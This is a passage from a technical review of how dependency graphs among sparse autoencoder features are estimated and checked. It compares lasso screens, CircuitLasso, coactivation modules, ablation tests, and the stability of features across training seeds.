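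*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, also combines a screen, separate lasso regressions and a null based on resampling. It covers Gemma Scope dictionaries on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, a biology collection. The graphs were again sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Raw correlation explained the graphs poorly. This finding is more informative because the paper screens by support, whereas a correlation screen would have allowed only edges that already had a high correlation.

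### What resampling and shuffling cannot detect

Resampling tests whether an edge recurs in other text from the same source, and shuffling tests whether unrelated features would produce it. An indirect link can pass both tests. For example, when a screen leaves out the San Francisco feature, a false edge appears between the Golden Gate Bridge and start-ups. That edge could recur in nearly every sample and in almost no shuffled copy.

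*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses a permutation null on models trained on single cells, keeping pairs of features that fire together more often than shuffled features would, at a significance level of 0.001. This test has the same limit, since it removes most chance links but keeps indirect ones. A null for direct links has to preserve each feature's relation to all the others, as the knockoff copies described earlier do.

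Neither test can find a missing edge. The screen deletes most exclusive and cancelling pairs before the lasso runs, so those pairs appear in none of the 30 samples, just like unrelated pairs.

Researchers could estimate this loss by fitting regressions for 1,000 randomly chosen features against the whole dictionary and measuring the share of selected neighbours missing from the shortlists. Once the covariances are available, checking every possible neighbour of these features takes about 13 billion multiplications per round, which is little work for a modern processor. The regressions would need many more than 200 tokens, or they would miss the same weak edges.

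### CircuitLasso

Unlike features in a single dictionary, features in an earlier layer can affect those in a later one. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use this order in a method called CircuitLasso. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, it minimises

‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ Σ|A|

Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the two layers' feature activations, with one row per feature and one column per sample. Each entry of A is the weight of one earlier feature in predicting one later feature, and a nonzero weight is an edge. This is neighbourhood regression with the predictors limited to the earlier layer. The regression holds the other earlier features fixed, but not the other later features.

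Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates how the output would change if one component's activation were replaced with its activation on a different prompt. EAP uses gradients, so it does not need to rerun the model for every edge. A variant, EAP-ig, averages the gradient over points between the two activations. The error score below is the number of edges to add or remove to turn the recovered circuit into the true one, averaged over 17 tasks.

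| Method | Average error | Share of errors that are missed edges | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 81% | 16 seconds |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 75% | 49 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 72% | 34 seconds |

On 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig had exactly the same score. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average error to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. These results are good evidence that a regression can match an intervention-based method on these circuits, but the circuits' nodes were attention and MLP outputs, not SAE features. The benchmark does not test dictionaries, where a later feature has thousands of possible parents, many of them near-duplicates.

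Yin and colleagues applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. They started from final-layer features that predicted the label and traced their strongest parents back through the model. A feature for words ending in "-self" had a counterpart in every layer from 8 to 12. In layer 11, the counterpart responded only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 also responded to other "-self" words.

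Other edges were harder to interpret. A hunger and thirst feature in layer 9 led to an eating feature in layer 10, which matches the usual order of events. But a feature for eating meals in layer 8 also led to the same hunger and thirst feature. This edge is not necessarily an error, because the order of layers shows only what the model computed first. But Yin and colleagues call one edge spurious, from hunger in layer 11 to "-self" in layer 12, and suggest that these concepts often appear in the same sentence in the data.

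Yin and colleagues checked the circuits by measuring how much of the model's behaviour remained with only the circuit, and how much remained without it. The circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention. They also removed individual edges and found that a small subset, together with its features, governed the predictions. This tests whether the circuit as a whole matters, so a circuit can pass even if it includes a few spurious edges.

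CircuitLasso was also tested on predicting people's professions from their biographies after gender-related features were removed. On Gemma 2 9B, it took 107 seconds and reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 908 seconds and 77.1% for SHIFT. This comparison does not test edges between features, because the regression went directly from one layer's features to the profession.

### Groups of features that fire together

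The strongest intervention results come from a graph built without holding other features fixed. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* builds a separate graph for each prompt, using the five most active features on each token at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. It links two features in adjacent layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, drops features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general, and treats each connected component as a possible module.

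The researchers then switched off the module for something in the prompt and amplified the module for something else. For example, when they asked for the capital of China, switched off the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, the model answered "Abuja". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
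|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, using the most influential feature alone gave 83%, 83% and 75%. The module changes more features than this baseline, so some of its advantage may come from its size. Comparing the module with an equally large group of features chosen without the graph would separate the effect of size from the effect of using the graph.

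The country modules were also specific. Switching them off left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Switching off the verb modules lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73%, even on unrelated tasks.

These success rates apply to modules that the researchers chose by hand. For country facts, they looked for components whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way, such as from Beijing to another capital. They then ran the main test with differently worded prompts, so the results show that the chosen modules generalise somewhat, but not how a typical component of the graph would behave.

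The individual links are much less certain. A prompt has few tokens, so any two features in adjacent layers that each fire only once, on the word "China", have a correlation of 1. Many links may be due only to this kind of overlap. Changing a whole module can't show whether any particular link inside it matters.

### Correlations between layers

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* connected features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small using 10 million tokens, and tested individual links directly. With a correlation cutoff of 0.95, a feature for the word "panic" continued through the first six layers. More than half of the features at each layer had no such counterpart in the layer before or after, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. Some later features behaved like combinations of earlier ones. For example, a feature for Estonia fired almost only when earlier features for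 the Baltic region and for Estonian names were both active.

For the ablation test, the researchers sampled feature pairs from ten bands of similarity, from weakest to strongest. They set the earlier feature to zero and measured the average change in the later one. The change grew with similarity on all four measures, although the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. They describe the measures as at least weak indicators of a causal effect, so a high correlation makes an effect more likely but does not establish one for a given pair.

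The test is also least informative for edges between near-copies of a feature in adjacent layers, which pass it most easily. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to the activation vector it receives, so removing a feature's direction in one layer removes most of it from the next layer's input and usually weakens a near-copy there. That effect confirms that the model passed the information on, but not that it computed anything new.

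A zero effect can also be misleading. If two earlier features are each enough to activate a later one, removing only one of them changes nothing. The researchers point out this problem, and it should be common in dictionaries with many near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates together would avoid it.

### Graphs as a replacement for feature lists

Several papers in 2026 proposed graphs as a more readable alternative to long lists of features. Winnicki and colleagues selected biology features by comparing a biology textbook with textbooks on history and geology. They then built the graph of shared sentences described earlier and a second graph linking features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. An automated system labelled the edges in both.

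Their main check was whether features from the same chapter lay close together in the first graph, and they did. The layout did not use the chapter labels, but the filter favored features concentrated in particular chapters, so the result is less surprising than it would be for an unfiltered dictionary. The check also tested only regions of the graph, not individual edges.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) represents each feature as its own small graph of the tokens that appear near its strong activations. It groups 2,048 features from GPT-2 Small by these graphs, by decoder similarity and by plain token counts, then checks how often a feature's main token type, such as letters or symbols, matches that of its group. Token counts gave the highest match rate, at 85.4%, followed by the graphs at 76.0% and decoder similarity at 75.4%.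 The graphs did separate out features for alphabetic text, which decoder similarity did not.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) links a parent feature to a child feature if the parent is active in at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by how strongly the child fires, and then removes redundant links. It discards features that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples, because their conditional probabilities are unreliable. For MP-SAEs, a type of SAE that can keep similar features from firing together, the graph is usually empty. Absorption could remove links in the same way, so a missing hierarchy may reflect how the dictionary was trained rather than what the model represents.

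### Why interventions can disagree with observed edges

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observed activations and outputs generally do not determine an intervention's effect. Ordinary text moves a model's activations in only some directions, so two functions can agree on every activation that text produces and still respond differently when a researcher pushes the activation in a new direction.

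In one of their examples, two quantities are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. More observations would not show which one the output depends on, because the two never differ. The same argument applies to partial correlations, which are also computed only from observed activations.

Guo and colleagues switched off single features in four models and compared the change in each model's output with two predictions. A gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe fitted to observed data did so in 17% to 35%. Part of the gap arises because the probe read only the last token. Many features never fired there, so the probe predicted no change, which they counted as wrong.

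Gradients could check edges between layers in a similar way, because a backward pass gives the effect of a small change in each earlier feature on a chosen later one. Larger changes can alter which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that predictions for TopK SAEs became much more accurate when the method reselected the active features after estimating the change. Without that step, it missed features that rose from just below the cutoff.

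A graph can also consist entirely of intervention results. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) switched off each of 4,065 features in one layer of a model trained on single-cell data and recorded 1,393,850 sizeable effects on features in three later layers, an average of 343 per feature. An earlier study had traced only 30 selected features and found 52,116 edges, or about 1,700 per feature. Features that researchers select for study may therefore be unusually well connected, although differences in the layers traced could also contribute to the gap.

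Doing this for the Gemma 2 27B dictionary would take about 32 times as many ablations for the same number of text samples. The result would still not be a dependency graph, because switching off a feature measures its total effect, including effects that pass through other features. The graph would therefore include indirect links.

### How many features survive a change of seed

All of these graphs depend on a particular dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for their starting weights. They matched features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matches directions between seeds for dictionaries of three sizes.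 The two papers use different matching rules, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Features in the dictionary | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

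When dictionaries are trained with different seeds, larger ones share a smaller fraction of their features, which is a problem for very large graphs. Training more dictionaries does not quickly solve it. With nine seeds for Pythia 160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all of them and 10% in almost none. More training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

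Stability also depended on the type of SAE. The figures above are for TopK. A ReLU SAE with a similar number of active features had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, was in between, with 62% stable and 3% unstable.

An edge can recur only if both of its features do. If 30% of features recurred, and the two features of an edge did so independently, at most 9% of edges could recur. If 75% of features recurred, the limit would be about 56%. The most repeatable edges in the Gemma 2 27B graph should recur more often than average, because they join common features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

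Two matched features can also lose their edge because a third feature has changed. If another seed adds a near-duplicate of one of them, their partial correlation can fall from 0.5 to 0.09, as in the earlier example, even though the two features are the same. Features with similar directions can still affect the output differently. In a vision model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a matched feature has the same effect on the output in both dictionaries. Only some pairs pass, and the share that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

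Researchers can't test the effect of the seed by comparing dictionaries within Gemma Scope, because the team behind it told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same seed. Agreement between two of its layers is therefore not independent evidence that an edge is real. Testing the seed's effect would require training new dictionaries from different seeds and estimating a graph for each.

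Groups of features may be more stable across seeds than single edges. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy much the same low-dimensional regions in every dictionary, but each SAE divides those regions differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that often fewer than half of features recur when the seed changes, while broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent. Comparing edges between matched groups would therefore be a fairer test than requiring every feature to match.

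More stable dictionaries would also help. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which made dictionaries of 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B more similar between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. The nodes of a graph over such a dictionary would be more reproducible, but the graph would probably include fewer rare features.
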